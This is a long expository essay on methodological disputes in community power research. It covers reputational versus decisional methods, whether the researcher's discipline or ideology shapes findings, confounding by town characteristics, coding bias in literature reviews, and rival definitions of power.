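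Polsby had asked how many top leaders a town has and what distinguishes them from the rest. Bonjean warned that a researcher can leave out leaders by ending the list too early, or include people who are not leaders by ending it too late. A list of fixed length is a particular problem when comparing towns. Larger towns tend to have more people who reach any given share of the nominations, so a list of ten excludes more of them.

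The cut-off does not always matter this much. In Riverview, Given and Mitchell counted anyone with at least four mentions as influential. Nobody had exactly three, so a cut-off of three would have produced the same six people, and a cut-off of five would have removed only one. Hunter's list in Atlanta had forty names and still looked like an elite, so a long list does not guarantee a pluralist result. Readers can judge such effects easily when the author reports the findings at several cut-offs.

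Another choice in the Ohio study probably had more effect. Given and Mitchell wanted to test the reputational method by checking whether the people it identified had influence in business, civic life, education and government. For civic life they chose six organizations, including the Chamber of Commerce and the Rotary Club, but used only three. They explain in a footnote that none of the influentials belonged to the Lions Club or the Kiwanis Club, and that all were too old for the Junior Chamber of Commerce. Those absences were evidence of the limits of the influentials' reach. The test was supposed to be able to count against the method, but leaving these organizations out made that reach look wider than the data suggested.

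### Women missing from the lists

All of these choices affect people near the edge of a list, but they can also remove a whole class of participants. Feminist researchers had noticed that women hardly appeared in studies of community power, and they suspected that the standard methods systematically hid women's political activity. Stonier tested this possibility in *Women in a community power structure*, a 1985 thesis at the University of British Columbia.

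Stonier chose a Canadian suburb that nobody had studied before and gave it a fictitious name. Because there was also no accepted theory of community power, she had to establish for herself who held power there and where women stood in relation to them. She used variations on the standard methods to identify men and women who were active in local politics. She then interviewed elected officials and other leaders about themselves, their memberships in key organizations, and their political activities and strategies.

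Stonier's search turned up women who had tried to influence economic issues and land use as well as education and welfare programs. They resembled the influential men in personal characteristics but lacked the organizational bases from which the men exercised power. Stonier gives three reasons why a standard study would under-report these women: voters seldom elected women to powerful posts, women were less likely than men to belong to the associations through which people organized political power, and they were less often active in the issues that mattered to the dominant men.

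Each reason affects a different procedure. A list of post-holders leaves out people who do not win elections. If a researcher collects names from business and civic associations, as Hunter did, people outside those associations are less likely to be listed. A study of decisions misses anyone who works mainly on issues the researcher did not select. Combining the methods would not necessarily solve the problem, because they would all omit many of the same people. Stonier adds that neither researchers nor informants had thought of women as influential in public decisions, so more interviews with the usual informants would not have helped much either.

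Stonier's evidence does not show that the standard methods were wrong about who was most powerful. She concluded that an elite ran the suburb. An organized opposition limited the dominant clique somewhat, but she did not think this amounted to the mutual control that some researchers associate with pluralism. The women she found had less power than the men in the clique and used it differently, so a list of the most powerful people could omit most of them and still be accurate. It would be a mistake, however, to read such a list as a description of everyone who shapes public policy. Stonier's results come from a single suburb. She had also adapted her methods to draw attention to women, so it is not surprising that she found more of them than earlier researchers had.

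She also compared her leaders with those in other studies. People from business, government and the independent professions predominated in every community she compared, regardless of the type of town or the research method. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that results are artifacts of the method, because if the method decided everything, the leaders' occupations should have changed with it. But researchers can agree that businesspeople and officials lead a town and still disagree about whether those leaders form a single group.

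A later student thesis suggests that counting the posts women hold can also overstate their power, whereas in Stonier's suburb it would have missed much of what women did. *Where My Girls At?* (2018), from Colby College, examined the place of women in the power structure of Waterville, Maine. Women there held positions of power, but their titles may not have given them equal influence, and they dominated the leadership only in community organizations. Both residents and leaders thought that the college and the city administration had the most influence.

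## The view that the researcher's discipline and politics come first

Researchers do not choose their informants, cut-offs and issue areas at random. Most of those who took up Hunter's method were fellow sociologists, and most of those who took up Dahl's were fellow political scientists. If a discipline teaches its students both to expect a certain kind of power structure and to use a certain method, the association between method and finding could begin with that training, before any fieldwork.

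### Discipline, method and finding

In October 1966, John Walton published a short research note, *Discipline, Method and Community Power*, which added the researcher's field to the review of methods and findings he had published that January. Sociologists had reported a single dominant group more often than political scientists had. Walton argued that this was because a researcher's discipline influences the choice of method, which in turn influences the finding. On this view, explaining why a study found an elite also requires explaining why its author chose to identify leaders by reputation.

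Discipline may also influence the finding directly, with each discipline's favorite method having no effect of its own. A sociologist who expects an elite might see one in council minutes as easily as in a list of nominations. The two explanations can produce the same association between method and finding. In a hypothetical set of 200 studies, sociologists carry out 100, using reputations in 80 and tracing decisions in 20, while political scientists carry out the other 100 with those proportions reversed. If only the method matters, 70 percent of reputational studies and 30 percent of decisional studies might find an elite, whoever carried them out. The same percentages would result if only discipline mattered and five in six sociologists and one in six political scientists found an elite, whatever method they used.

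| Invented studies | Number | Elite findings if only method matters | Elite findings if only discipline matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociologists using reputations | 80 | 56 | 67 |
| Sociologists tracing decisions | 20 | 6 | 17 |
| Political scientists using reputations | 20 | 14 | 3 |
| Political scientists tracing decisions | 80 | 24 | 13 |
| All reputational studies | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| All decisional studies | 100 | 30 | 30 |

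Both explanations predict the same link between methods and findings, so a reviewer who records only those two things cannot tell which explanation is right. Studies by researchers who used the other discipline's method can settle the question. If political scientists who use the reputational method find elites about as often as sociologists who use it, the method is responsible for the findings, but if they mostly find pluralism, their discipline is responsible.

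Such researchers were scarce. At the proportions in the table, a review of 33 studies would include only three or four political scientists who used reputations, and one miscoded study could change the answer. In 1970, James Curtis and John Petras counted well over 600 publications on community power, of which more than eighty were systematic attempts to describe the whole power structure of a particular town. They examined these using the sociology of knowledge, which studies how people's social position affects what they take to be true, and suggested procedures for research in fields with "chronic controversies". At the table's proportions, eighty studies would include eight political scientists who used reputations. Five or six of the eight would find an elite if only method mattered, and one or two if only discipline did. Eight cases are enough to notice a difference that large, but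 too few to measure it well.

If Walton's chain is correct, sociologists and political scientists who use the same method will reach the same findings, and a reviewer who compares them may wrongly conclude that discipline is irrelevant. In the table's method-only column, sociologists find an elite in 62 of their 100 studies and political scientists in 38 of theirs, because discipline influences which method they choose. Holding the method constant removes this effect from the comparison.

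### Choosing a method to suit a view of politics

The first step in this argument, that discipline shapes the choice of method, has some support. Aiken found that sociologists strongly favored using reputations alone. Dickens and colleagues trace this preference to how each discipline defined power. Many sociologists followed Max Weber, who defined power as the chance of getting one's way even against resistance. A person can have this chance without ever using it, so it makes sense to look for indirect evidence such as a reputation or an important post. Political scientists more often used definitions like Dahl's, which count only power that someone has exercised, so they naturally studied decisions.

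Sociologists and political scientists also started from different assumptions about society. Robert Lynd, a sociologist, wrote that organized power exists "always and everywhere" because it maintains a society's version of order. Polsby, a political scientist, held that a researcher could not justify any presumption about the structure of power. A researcher who accepts Lynd's premise can ask who belongs to a town's power structure without first asking whether one exists.

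David Ricci attributed researchers' choice of method to their politics, a less charitable explanation than that they honestly apply what they learned in graduate school. As Dickens and colleagues quote him, he inferred that the disciplines are staffed by people "of conflicting outlook", whose satisfaction or dissatisfaction with society determines the shape of their research. On this view, researchers who want to portray American politics unfavorably will choose the reputational or positional method, and those who want to defend it will trace decisions.

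If Ricci means that researchers deliberately choose a method for its likely findings, they must know roughly what it will find before using it. By the late 1960s anyone in the field could have known this, because Walton had published the pattern linking methods to findings. Hunter could hardly have known, since he was the first to try the reputational method in a city. Ricci's explanation therefore fits later studies better than Hunter's, which began the controversy.

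Discipline is also an imperfect guide to politics. Dickens and colleagues list several prominent sociologists who leaned toward pluralism, including Talcott Parsons, Daniel Bell and Seymour Martin Lipset. One of the harshest attacks on Dahl came from a political scientist, James Petras (not the Petras who wrote with Curtis). His *Aseptic Neutrality* (1970) argued that Dahl's values had shaped the problems he noticed, the data he collected and the conclusions he drew. Petras thought the crucial step was deciding what counted as political. Dahl followed matters that government officials decide, and so left out corporate decisions about jobs and investment. Petras complained that even on urban redevelopment, Dahl had not worked out who profited, who had to move and who paid.

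The two men also interpreted the same facts differently. New Haven's early mayors came from patrician families, later ones were manufacturers, and after 1899 men of immigrant descent held the office. Dahl described this as a movement from oligarchy to pluralism. Petras thought that the rich had given up city hall because it no longer mattered much to them, as business became national and the important decisions moved elsewhere. He compared New Haven with "Middletown", the city Lynd and his wife Helen had studied, where lower-status people also gained office while business gained the standing the mayor had once held.

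Choosing between the reputational and decisional methods would not have settled this disagreement about the mayors. If values caused it, they shaped the interpretation directly, not through the choice of method as Walton's chain requires. But Petras's essay is weak evidence that values caused it, because he infers Dahl's values largely from Dahl's conclusions and then uses those values to explain the conclusions. An admirer of Dahl could make the same argument against Petras, whose own account relies heavily on "monopoly capitalism". Avoiding this circularity requires measuring researchers' views separately from their findings.

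### The Kansas survey

Dickens and colleagues measured such views at the University of Kansas. They distributed 184 questionnaires to faculty and graduate students in sociology, political science, philosophy and economics. They reported 104 responses, although their tables add up to 105. The questionnaire had 16 statements about power, each with five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Each answer scored one to five points, with more points for more elitist answers, so totals could range from 16 to 80.

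Dickens and colleagues ranked everyone by total score and divided the ranking in half. The more elitist half contained 25 of the 36 sociologists but only 5 of the 27 political scientists. Someone guessing which half each of these 63 people belonged to would make at least 30 mistakes without knowing their disciplines, but 16 if they knew them. The philosophers and economists divided almost evenly, with 22 of 42 in the more elitist half. The political scientists were further from the philosophers and economists than the sociologists were.

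The researchers also found no statistically significant relationship between the scores and academic rank, parents' occupations or the size of the place where each person grew up. The sample was too small to examine several of these traits together, but the simple comparisons gave no sign that family background explained the difference between disciplines.

The "elitist half" was elitist only relative to the other respondents. The dividing line appears to have fallen between 53 and 54 points, but a person who answered "uncertain" to every statement would have scored 48. Someone who leaned slightly toward the elitist view could therefore land in the pluralist half. The survey shows that the two departments differed, but not that most of Kansas's political scientists were pluralists.

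Dickens and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one university and had no random sample. The response rates are also a concern, because about 35 of 40 sociologists returned the questionnaire but only 27 of 62 political scientists did. If the missing political scientists had divided in the same proportions as the sociologists, about 47 percent of all political scientists would have been in the elitist half, compared with 69 percent of the sociologists. Under this rather pessimistic assumption, the gap shrinks by more than half but remains.

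A more serious limitation is that the survey measured opinions, not research. It had no questions about whether respondents had ever studied a town, or whether their opinions had affected how they did it. The findings might even have shaped the opinions. Hunter's book was 23 years old by 1976, and sociologists who had read it, along with Mills, had some reason to believe that elites run things. One survey also cannot show whether sociology teaches distrust of American politics or attracts people who already feel it. Dickens and colleagues recommended following students over time to find out.

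### Seventy-one teams and one set of data

A stronger test would record researchers' views first, then give them all the same evidence and compare their results. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues ran such an experiment on a different subject in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022). They recruited 158 researchers in 71 teams, mostly sociologists and political scientists, and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs such as health care and housing. Before any analysis, each researcher said whether immigration laws should become tougher or more relaxed. The teams first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then extended it as they thought best.

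They produced 1,253 estimates, which clustered around zero but had long tails in both directions. At the 10th percentile, a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population reduced support for social programs by about seven percentage points. At the 90th percentile, the same rise increased support by about five points.

Differences between towns could always explain the pattern in the 1960s reviews. That explanation doesn't apply here, because every team worked with the same countries and survey answers. The researchers also stated their views in advance, so nobody had to infer their politics from their department or their conclusions. The organizers collected results even from teams that found nothing interesting, whereas Walton and the other reviewers could use only published results.

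The experiment tests a narrower kind of choice than Hunter and Dahl faced, because its teams did not have to decide what evidence to collect. A closer equivalent would send dozens of researchers with recorded views into one town and let each decide whom to interview and which decisions to trace.

Breznau and colleagues called the variation in results idiosyncratic and concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain it. Borjas and Breznau (2026) later reached the opposite conclusion from the same data in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. They classified 31 teams as pro-immigration, 9 as anti-immigration and 31 as moderate. After adjusting for the teams' disciplines, skills, experience and size, they found that pro-immigration teams' estimates were on average 8.5 percentage points higher than those of anti-immigration teams (standard error 3.1). This means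 that pro-immigration teams tended to report a more favorable effect of immigration on support for social programs.

Borjas and Breznau say that the original analysis missed this because it held the design of each statistical model constant while looking for an effect of ideology. If researchers' views influence which design they choose, and the design influences the estimate, holding the design constant removes that effect. Reviewers can make the same mistake with Walton's chain.

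Borjas and Breznau traced most of the difference to five choices. Teams chose whether to combine several survey questions into one measure, and whether to count immigrants already in a country or those arriving each year. They also chose whether to model variation across countries and years, whether to use all the available countries, and whether to include the 2016 survey. Teams combined these choices in 58 ways. Borjas and Breznau gave each combination the average estimate from all the models that used it, then compared the averages for the combinations each side had chosen. The two sides' averages differed by 5.8 points, or 68 percent of the original 8.5-point difference.

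That share may be too high. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, so those averages come entirely from their estimates. If something else in their models had lowered the estimates, the calculation would still attribute that effect to the five choices.

Other participants also graded the designs without knowing whose they were or what results they had produced. Moderate teams received the best average grade and pro-immigration teams the worst. Borjas and Breznau caution that better grades do not make the moderates' estimates more accurate. Graders may have preferred conventional designs, and an unconventional one can be closer to the truth.

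The main result depends on how the analysis handles discipline. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, report that without adjustments the difference between the two kinds of team was about 5 points and not statistically significant. Adjusting for discipline alone raised it to about 10 points. They defend the adjustment by arguing that a person's discipline may affect both their politics and the methods they learn. In that case, the fair comparison is between people with similar training who hold different views.

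Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, say a coding error in this adjustment effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. A blog post about the critique, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, explains that some disciplinary categories contained only one team. Adjusting for such a category absorbs whatever the team found, so the team no longer contributes to the estimated effect of ideology. After Auspurg and Brüderl corrected this, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they used the outcome measure and weighting from the 2022 paper.

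Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that there was no coding error and that they see no reason to change their conclusions. Their supplement gives them some support, since a simpler adjustment for the lead researcher's discipline still gave a significant difference of 6.8 points. In another version of the reply, posted under the same title, Breznau and Borjas (2026) add that their critics have re-examined more than ten studies and found every one fragile, which might suggest that the critics are biased. This argument is weak because people who check others' work are more likely to publish when they find a problem, and because the critics' record has no bearing on whether the four teams dropped out.

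Both sides also tried many alternative models and counted how often the effect appeared. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found a statistically significant effect, by a lenient standard, in 88 percent of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84, and according to the blog post, 81 showed no significant effect. Each side decided which models were reasonable enough to include. With only nine anti-immigration teams in the data, how a few teams are treated can change the result, so an effect of political views on these estimates is possible but unproven. The effect of design choices is much better established, because teams with identical data produced such different estimates.

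A reader of the blog post raised the more basic objection that nobody can say which result is pro-immigration. Some libertarians favor immigration partly because they expect it to weaken support for welfare programs, while many left-wing academics hope it will strengthen that support. Ricci's argument similarly assumes that anyone who reports finding an elite is criticizing American politics. This was true of Mills, but another researcher could find that a few businessmen ran a town and think they ran it well.

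## The view that differences between towns and coding errors explain the pattern

Sociologists and political scientists may also have reported different power structures because they studied different towns and described them accurately. Terry Clark, who spent much of his career comparing American cities, was the best-known advocate of this view. In August 1968 he, W. Kornblum, H. Bloom and S. Tobias published "Discipline, Method, Community Structure, and Decision-Making" in *The American Sociologist*. The title closely echoed that of Walton's 1966 note on discipline and method, but added community structure as a possible cause.

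Dickens and colleagues cite this article for the view that discipline and method are unrelated to findings. They mention it directly after Aiken's correlation of 0.38 and do not try to reconcile the two. Clark's group may have found no association in the studies they examined, in which case they disagreed with Walton, Gilbert and Aiken about the facts. Or they may have found an association that disappeared when they compared similar towns. In that case, everyone's figures could be right, because method can correlate with findings at 0.38 without affecting them. The wording in Dickens and colleagues fits the first reading better, while the article's title suggests the second.

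Others who wrote about Walton's note did not necessarily doubt the association. S. H. Hildahl responded in 1970 with a "note on" Walton's note, but Hynson (1973), in *Sociology of Knowledge and Its Application for Social Sciences*, cites both Hildahl and Walton as agreeing that the two disciplines tend to report different power structures. The stronger challenge to the reviews is therefore that the pattern exists but has a different cause.

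### How town size could produce the pattern

Suppose that only a town's size affects who holds power there, and that 75 percent of small towns and 25 percent of large towns have a pyramidal structure. Researchers publish 20 studies in which they ask about reputations, mostly in small towns, and 20 in which they trace decisions, mostly in large ones. Both methods identify each town's structure correctly.

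| Invented studies | In small towns | In large towns | Pyramidal findings in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reputational studies | 16 studies, 12 pyramidal | 4 studies, 1 pyramidal | 13 (65%) |
| 20 decisional studies | 4 studies, 3 pyramidal | 16 studies, 4 pyramidal | 7 (35%) |

In small towns, researchers find a pyramid three times in four with either method, and in large towns, one time in four. The overall difference of 13 pyramids against 7, a correlation of 0.30, comes entirely from which towns researchers studied with each method. A reviewer who looks only at the last column may mistake it for evidence that the reputational method exaggerates elites.

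When method has no effect of its own, the misleading correlation between method and finding equals town size's correlation with method multiplied by its correlation with the finding. In the table, these are 0.6 and 0.5, which gives 0.30. If researchers had chosen towns without regard to size, the correlation between size and method would be zero, and so would the product, however much large and small towns differed.

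Researchers might have practical reasons to study small towns by reputation and large cities by tracing decisions. In a town of 5,000, a few well-placed informants can know everyone of importance, so asking for names is quick. A large city has daily newspapers, agency files and formal hearings, which make decisions easier to reconstruct. But the best-known studies do not consistently follow this pattern. Rice lists Baton Rouge, Ypsilanti, Seattle and Dallas among the cities that researchers studied by reputation after Hunter, and Seattle and Dallas were both much larger than New Haven. Presthus, by contrast, traced decisions in two small communities. Atlanta had about twice New Haven's population, so if size explained the difference between Hunter's and Dahl's findings, Hunter should have found pluralism rather than Dahl.

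Traits other than a town's size could also matter. According to Dickens and colleagues, Clark had by 1968 proposed that power structure was linked to size, urbanization, industrialization, the type of city government and residents' social and economic position. Aiken and Alford cite Crain and Rosenthal, who studied issues from school desegregation to putting fluoride in the water and found that residents of high social and economic status had more power over local government, which tended to produce controversy and disperse power.

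Aiken and Alford also suggest why power might be more dispersed in some cities than in others. They define a "center of power" as a coalition likely to act as a unit on a variety of issues, typically built around an organization such as a corporation, the local medical society or a neighborhood group. The more centers a city has, the less likely any one of them is to be able to dominate an issue. New centers form as a city grows, and over the decades they learn what to expect of one another. Aiken and Alford therefore treat a city's size and age as rough signs of how many centers it has and how well they are connected. They did not count the centers directly, so this part of the argument is plausible but untested.

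Age would fit the contrasting findings from Atlanta and New Haven better than size does, because New Haven is about two centuries older. The date of a study could also matter. *Community Power Studies* contrasts Middletown before the Second World War, where the Lynds found business in control, with the postwar New Haven that Dahl described. Dahl himself thought New Haven had changed considerably after 1953. With only two cities, though, someone who tries enough traits will always find several that fit the findings, and only a larger set of studies can show which of them matter.

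### The same objection in reverse

Someone who thinks the pattern is an artifact of method can use the same 40 studies to argue the opposite. Suppose that size has no effect, and that reputational studies find a pyramid 75 percent of the time and decisional studies 25 percent. The 20 studies of small towns will then report 13 pyramids and the 20 studies of large towns will report 7. A reviewer who recorded size but not method would find a correlation of 0.30 between small size and pyramids, and might wrongly conclude that being small makes a town more likely to have an elite.

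Anyone who relates the traits of towns to published findings faces a serious difficulty, because researchers may have used different methods in different kinds of town. If Clark's group found that certain traits predicted the published findings, part of that association could have come from the methods. The analysis has to include both town traits and methods, whichever cause a reviewer prefers.

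As with discipline and method, the most informative studies are those that go against the usual pairing, here the four reputational studies of large towns and the four decisional studies of small ones. If only size matters, one of these reputational studies and three of the decisional studies should report a pyramid. If only method matters, the counts should be reversed. The results of the other 32 studies would be the same either way.

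Eight is a small number of studies to base a conclusion on. If a reviewer compares the two methods separately in small and large towns, then averages the two differences, the margin of error is about plus or minus 34 percentage points, which is larger than the original 30-point difference between the methods. A reviewer could therefore control for size, find no effect of method, and still be unable to rule out an effect as large as the original difference. If Clark's group reached their conclusion after controlling for several traits at once, they probably had the same problem, since each added trait divides the studies into smaller groups.

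Gilbert had the most suitable data for such an analysis. Her file on 166 communities records the towns' traits, the research methods, and the researchers' sex, universities and motives for doing the research. However, her income figures are for 1950 and 1960, while the studies go back to 1920. A town that a researcher visited in 1928 may have been far richer or poorer by 1950, so controlling for income in the wrong year removes only part of the confounding.

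### How much the towns could account for

By the product rule, a town trait can account for all of Aiken's 0.38 only if its correlations with method and with the finding multiply to 0.38. No correlation can be greater than 1, so each must be at least 0.38. If several traits work together, their best combined prediction must also have a correlation of at least 0.38 with the findings, which means accounting for at least 14 percent of the variation in them.

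That is a modest requirement, but town size alone may barely meet it. *Community structure and leadership structure*, a University of Houston thesis that reworked studies by Clark and by Grimes, Bonjean and Lineberry, found population a weak though statistically significant predictor of leadership. In a sample of 39, a correlation must be about 0.32 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Suppose population's correlation with leadership was close to that, and researchers' choice of method was as strongly related to town size as in the invented table. Size would then produce a correlation of about 0.19 between method and finding, half of what Aiken observed.

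Form of government, the best predictor in the thesis, might explain some of the rest of the pattern. This would require that researchers who relied on reputations disproportionately studied reformed cities, where power was more concentrated. That could have happened unintentionally if sociologists studied the nearest convenient city while political scientists looked for lively party politics. The thesis links reform to power structure, but the explanation also needs a link between reform and the choice of method, which the thesis does not address.

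Clark had already gathered evidence that avoids the problem of different methods in different towns. *Comparative Study of Community Decision-Making* (Clark, 2008) documents interviews from the 1960s in 51 cities in 22 states. (2008 is the date of the archive's current edition.) In each city, interviewers questioned eight prominent people, including the mayor, the chairmen of both parties, a labor leader, a newspaper editor or publisher, and the presidents of the Chamber of Commerce and the largest bank. They asked about decisions on urban renewal, mayoral elections, air pollution, race relations, schools and several other matters. The researchers combined the answers into indexes for each city.

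The procedure was the same everywhere, so differences between the cities cannot come from a sociologist having studied one and a political scientist another. Studies of this kind also count against the strongest artifact claim, that a method produces its usual pattern however power is really distributed, because cities studied in the same way would then all look alike. Clark's link between reformed government and centralized decision-making also rests only partly on informants. Public records show whether a city has a manager or puts party labels on the ballot, so the informants' opinions about who had power could not have affected that side of the comparison.

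Still, using the same procedure in every city does not remove its bias. Eight informants may know most of the people involved in a decision in a city of 50,000 but could miss many of them in a city of 700,000. The large city would then look more centralized than it was, and the measured effect of size would be smaller than the true one. Clark's cities also had populations between 50,000 and 750,000, so the sample leaves out the small towns where, according to Given and Mitchell, several researchers had found a few people in control. If the main difference is between farm towns and cities, a sample with no farm towns will understate it.

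In *Community or Communities?*, Clark gives another reason to doubt that population is enough, complaining that most writers on community power treated places with widely differing functions as the same kind of thing. Clark proposed classifying communities by function before comparing them. A suburb from which most adults commute, a town with one large factory and a county seat might each have 20,000 residents. The factory's managers have an obvious stake in taxes, roads and zoning, while the suburb may have no large employer. Reviewers who control only for population would treat these three towns as identical, so they could still mistake an effect of function for an effect of method.

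The artifact side can fairly reply that, after each failure, defenders of the towns explanation can always appeal to another trait that the last reviewer did not measure. For the explanation to be worth testing, they have to name the trait in advance and show that it is associated with both the method and the finding. Clark's proposal at least commits its supporters to particular functions and indicators of them.

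### Towns that more than one researcher studied

Towns studied more than once create a different problem. Researchers tend to return to a town because an earlier conclusion was controversial, often with the rival method and some expectation of getting a different answer. Jennings went to Atlanta after Hunter, and Domhoff reexamined New Haven after Dahl. A review that includes both the original study and the restudy counts a dispute about one town as evidence from two.

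If a town's original study and its restudy disagree in the usual direction, both fit the pattern. Suppose that ten of the 57 studies in Aiken's review were five such pairs. If the studies divided evenly by method and finding, the remaining 47 would show a correlation of only about 0.25. There is no evidence that Aiken's list contained as many as five pairs, but the example shows how a few towns with conflicting studies could strengthen the apparent effect.

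Yet differences between towns matter least in these pairs. If two researchers study the same city within a few years and reach opposite conclusions, the size of the city cannot be the reason. Someone who thinks the method produces the pattern could therefore argue that the pairs deserve more weight than the other studies, provided the city had not changed between the two studies and the second researcher had not gone there to win an argument. Tests that apply several methods in one town at the same time meet the first condition far better.

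### What reviewers made of vague reports

All of these calculations assume that the reviewers recorded the findings correctly. This was hard to do for many of the original studies, which were not written to fit Walton's four categories or any other scheme. Michael Nelson addressed the problem in a 1974 article in *Social Forces* on the validity of secondary analyses, meaning analyses that reuse other people's published studies.

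Two accounts of M. Kent Jennings's 1964 book on Atlanta disagree about both its method and its finding. Rice treats it as a decisional study with a pluralist finding. Who Rules America's *power structure research*, a history of the field on Domhoff's website, cites it as one of several later studies that used both methods and showed that Hunter was right about the city. A reviewer who followed Rice would record a study that fits the usual pattern, while one who followed the website would record mixed methods and an elite finding, which do not fit it.

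Domhoff has defended Hunter for decades, so his reading is hardly neutral. But the disagreement could arise without carelessness or loyalty. After reading the same chapter, a coder who asks how many people took part in Atlanta's decisions might record "elite", while another who asks whether the same people prevailed every time might record "pluralist". Rice himself doubts that the two camps were describing very different things. He cites Kenneth Prewitt and Alan Stone, who took the findings of both approaches to mean that a small group of people govern America's cities.

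Some researchers wanted to make such judgments less drastic. According to Rice, A. M. Rose suggested comparing the different approaches and then ranking communities along a continuum from elitist to pluralist, and William Schultze called for standard terms and standard ways of choosing issues. On a continuum, a doubtful case shifts a town's position slightly instead of changing its category. Coders would still have to agree on what a high position meant, and neither proposal could fix studies already published.

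If vagueness leads coders to make random mistakes, those mistakes weaken an association instead of creating one. For example, if the studies divide evenly between the two findings and a reviewer records the wrong finding in one case out of ten, regardless of the method, the observed correlation will be 80 percent of the true one. Aiken's 0.38 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.48. On this point the artifact side has a stronger argument than the critics of the reviews, because random errors would mean that the reviews had understated the pattern.

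### Coders who knew the method

Coding errors could produce the pattern only if they leaned toward each method's usual finding. Reviewers could easily make such errors without being dishonest. A reviewer who has just read how the researcher collected nominations, and who expects this method to find an elite, would read "a group of influential men who often work together" as describing a pyramid. After a chapter on school board votes, the reviewer might read the same words as describing a coalition.

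Suppose that method and finding are unrelated, and that half of the studies in each group are really pyramidal. A reviewer codes the clear reports correctly but codes every unclear one according to what its method usually finds. The resulting correlation equals the share of unclear reports, so if one report in ten is unclear, it will be 0.10. To produce a correlation of 0.38, the reviewer would have to code 38 percent of all reports this way, or about 22 of Aiken's 57. About half of those guesses would be right by chance, so about 11 codes would be wrong.

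Eleven errors in the same direction are a lot for a reviewer who reads with ordinary care, so it seems unlikely that biased coding produced the whole association. The artifact side can add that Walton, Gilbert and Aiken would each have had to make similar mistakes, but they worked on much of the same literature and would have found the same reports unclear, which weakens the argument. Five or six biased codes are easier to believe and would account for about half of the correlation. Differences between towns could then explain much of the rest, so the critics do not need either explanation to account for the whole correlation.

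The usual protection is to have one person record the method and another, who has not seen the chapter on methods, record the power structure. In the experiment with 71 research teams, participants graded one another's designs without knowing the results, for much the same reason. This is harder with town studies because the evidence itself can reveal the method. A chapter that ranks forty men by their votes, for example, can only have come from one kind of study. An editor would have to reduce each report to a neutral summary of who led on what, and would then be making many of the judgments that the coder was supposed to make without knowing the method.

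Gilbert's questionnaire went beyond the published reports by asking the original researchers what they had found. This would settle some unclear cases, but the researchers' answers would still depend on the method they had used. A sociologist who had spent a year interviewing bankers about other bankers would probably describe the town in terms of elites, and a reviewer who copied that description accurately would have made no coding error.

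## Whether one method is right or each measures a different kind of power

Calling a finding an artifact of the method implies that power in the town was really distributed differently. The pluralists said this about findings that an elite ruled, because they thought that studies of reputations and studies of decisions were trying to measure the same thing and that only the studies of decisions succeeded. Other writers thought the methods measured different kinds of power. If so, one researcher could find that bankers were the most powerful people in a town and another that the mayor was, and both could be right under their own definitions of power.

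### Reputation as a faulty instrument

A reputational study produces a collection of opinions about power. The first criticism on Aiken and Mott's list, which Rice reproduces, is that these opinions are not power itself. Polsby asked how anyone could know that Hunter's judges were correct, or that they agreed on what made someone a top leader. Wolfinger was harsher, writing in "A Plea for a Decent Burial" that the method's findings were "often invalidated and never confirmed".

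Dahl had already proposed a replacement in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*. To show that an elite rules, a researcher has to name a definite group, find important decisions on which others opposed what the group wanted, and show that the group regularly won. Collecting nominations completes only the first step. Jones and Kaufman had similarly complained in 1954 that Hunter never showed that Atlanta would have run differently without its elite.

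Seattle provides a small test of this kind. Wolfinger (1971) recalls in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* that Delbert Miller used reputations to identify a power structure of big businessmen there. By Miller's own account, the most important issue of the period was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have banned compulsory union membership. Most of the reputed leaders favored it but were afraid to say so in public, and it failed. One defeat does not mean that these men usually lost, but despite their reputation for power, they would not fight openly on the most important issue.

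Domhoff argues that Dahl avoided the question of who rules by making it look like a question about method. Even if Domhoff is right about Dahl's motives, anyone who claims that forty people run Atlanta still has to explain what those people won and against whom. The more serious problem with Dahl's test is that it applies only where the elite and its opponents openly disagree.

### Reputation as a resource

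D'Antonio and Erickson based their defense of the reputational method on five years of research in two cities on the U.S.-Mexico border. They did not find it surprising that informants ranked people similarly for status and for influence. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that informants confuse the two, because accurate rankings would also be similar if high standing helps people get their way. The similarity alone therefore does not show whether the informants were confused.

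Gamson defended the method differently. In his study of New England communities, as Rice describes it, he treated reputation as a resource, much like money. A respected banker who endorses a school bond can win over voters who trust the banker but know nothing about the bond, and can do the same for a hospital the next year. This is roughly what Gamson meant by calling reputation a "stable and generalized persuasion resource". He thought researchers should judge the method by how well it measures reputation, not by whether the people on the list actually influence decisions. He suggested a "decent convalescence" for the method instead of the burial Wolfinger had called for.

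If reputation is one resource among several, as this defense holds, Hunter's list shows who had that resource in Atlanta but does not establish that these men made the city's policy. Some people are too busy to use their reputations locally, as Coca-Cola's chairman apparently was, and others achieve more with money or votes. Scott treats the method as evidence only of images of power. Gamson's claim is stronger, because an image that people believe has effects even if it began as a mistake. If everyone wrongly believes that a banker can block any project, nobody will propose a project the banker dislikes, and the belief becomes more or less true.

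Reputation may also be less general than Gamson supposed. *Who Steals my Purse Steals Trash* (Knoke 1998) questions the usual assumption that ratings of influence form a single ranking from low to high. If they do not, a single list hides differences between issue areas, much as Wolfinger objected.

### Power that leaves no trace in decisions

Dahl's definition allows a person to have power without winning a recorded vote. *The Concept of Power* (1957) expresses the amount of power as the difference between two probabilities: the chance that someone does something if the powerful person intervenes, and the chance that they do it without that intervention. Suppose a mayor would drop nine in ten plans if a bank opposed them and one in ten if it did not. The bank's power over those plans is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The bank can have this power in a year when it opposes nothing, but a researcher who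 traces that year's decisions will have no cases from which to estimate the first probability.

Mayors also try to guess what the bank will oppose. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Imagine a mayor with 40 projects in mind. The bank would oppose ten of them and can stop any project it opposes.

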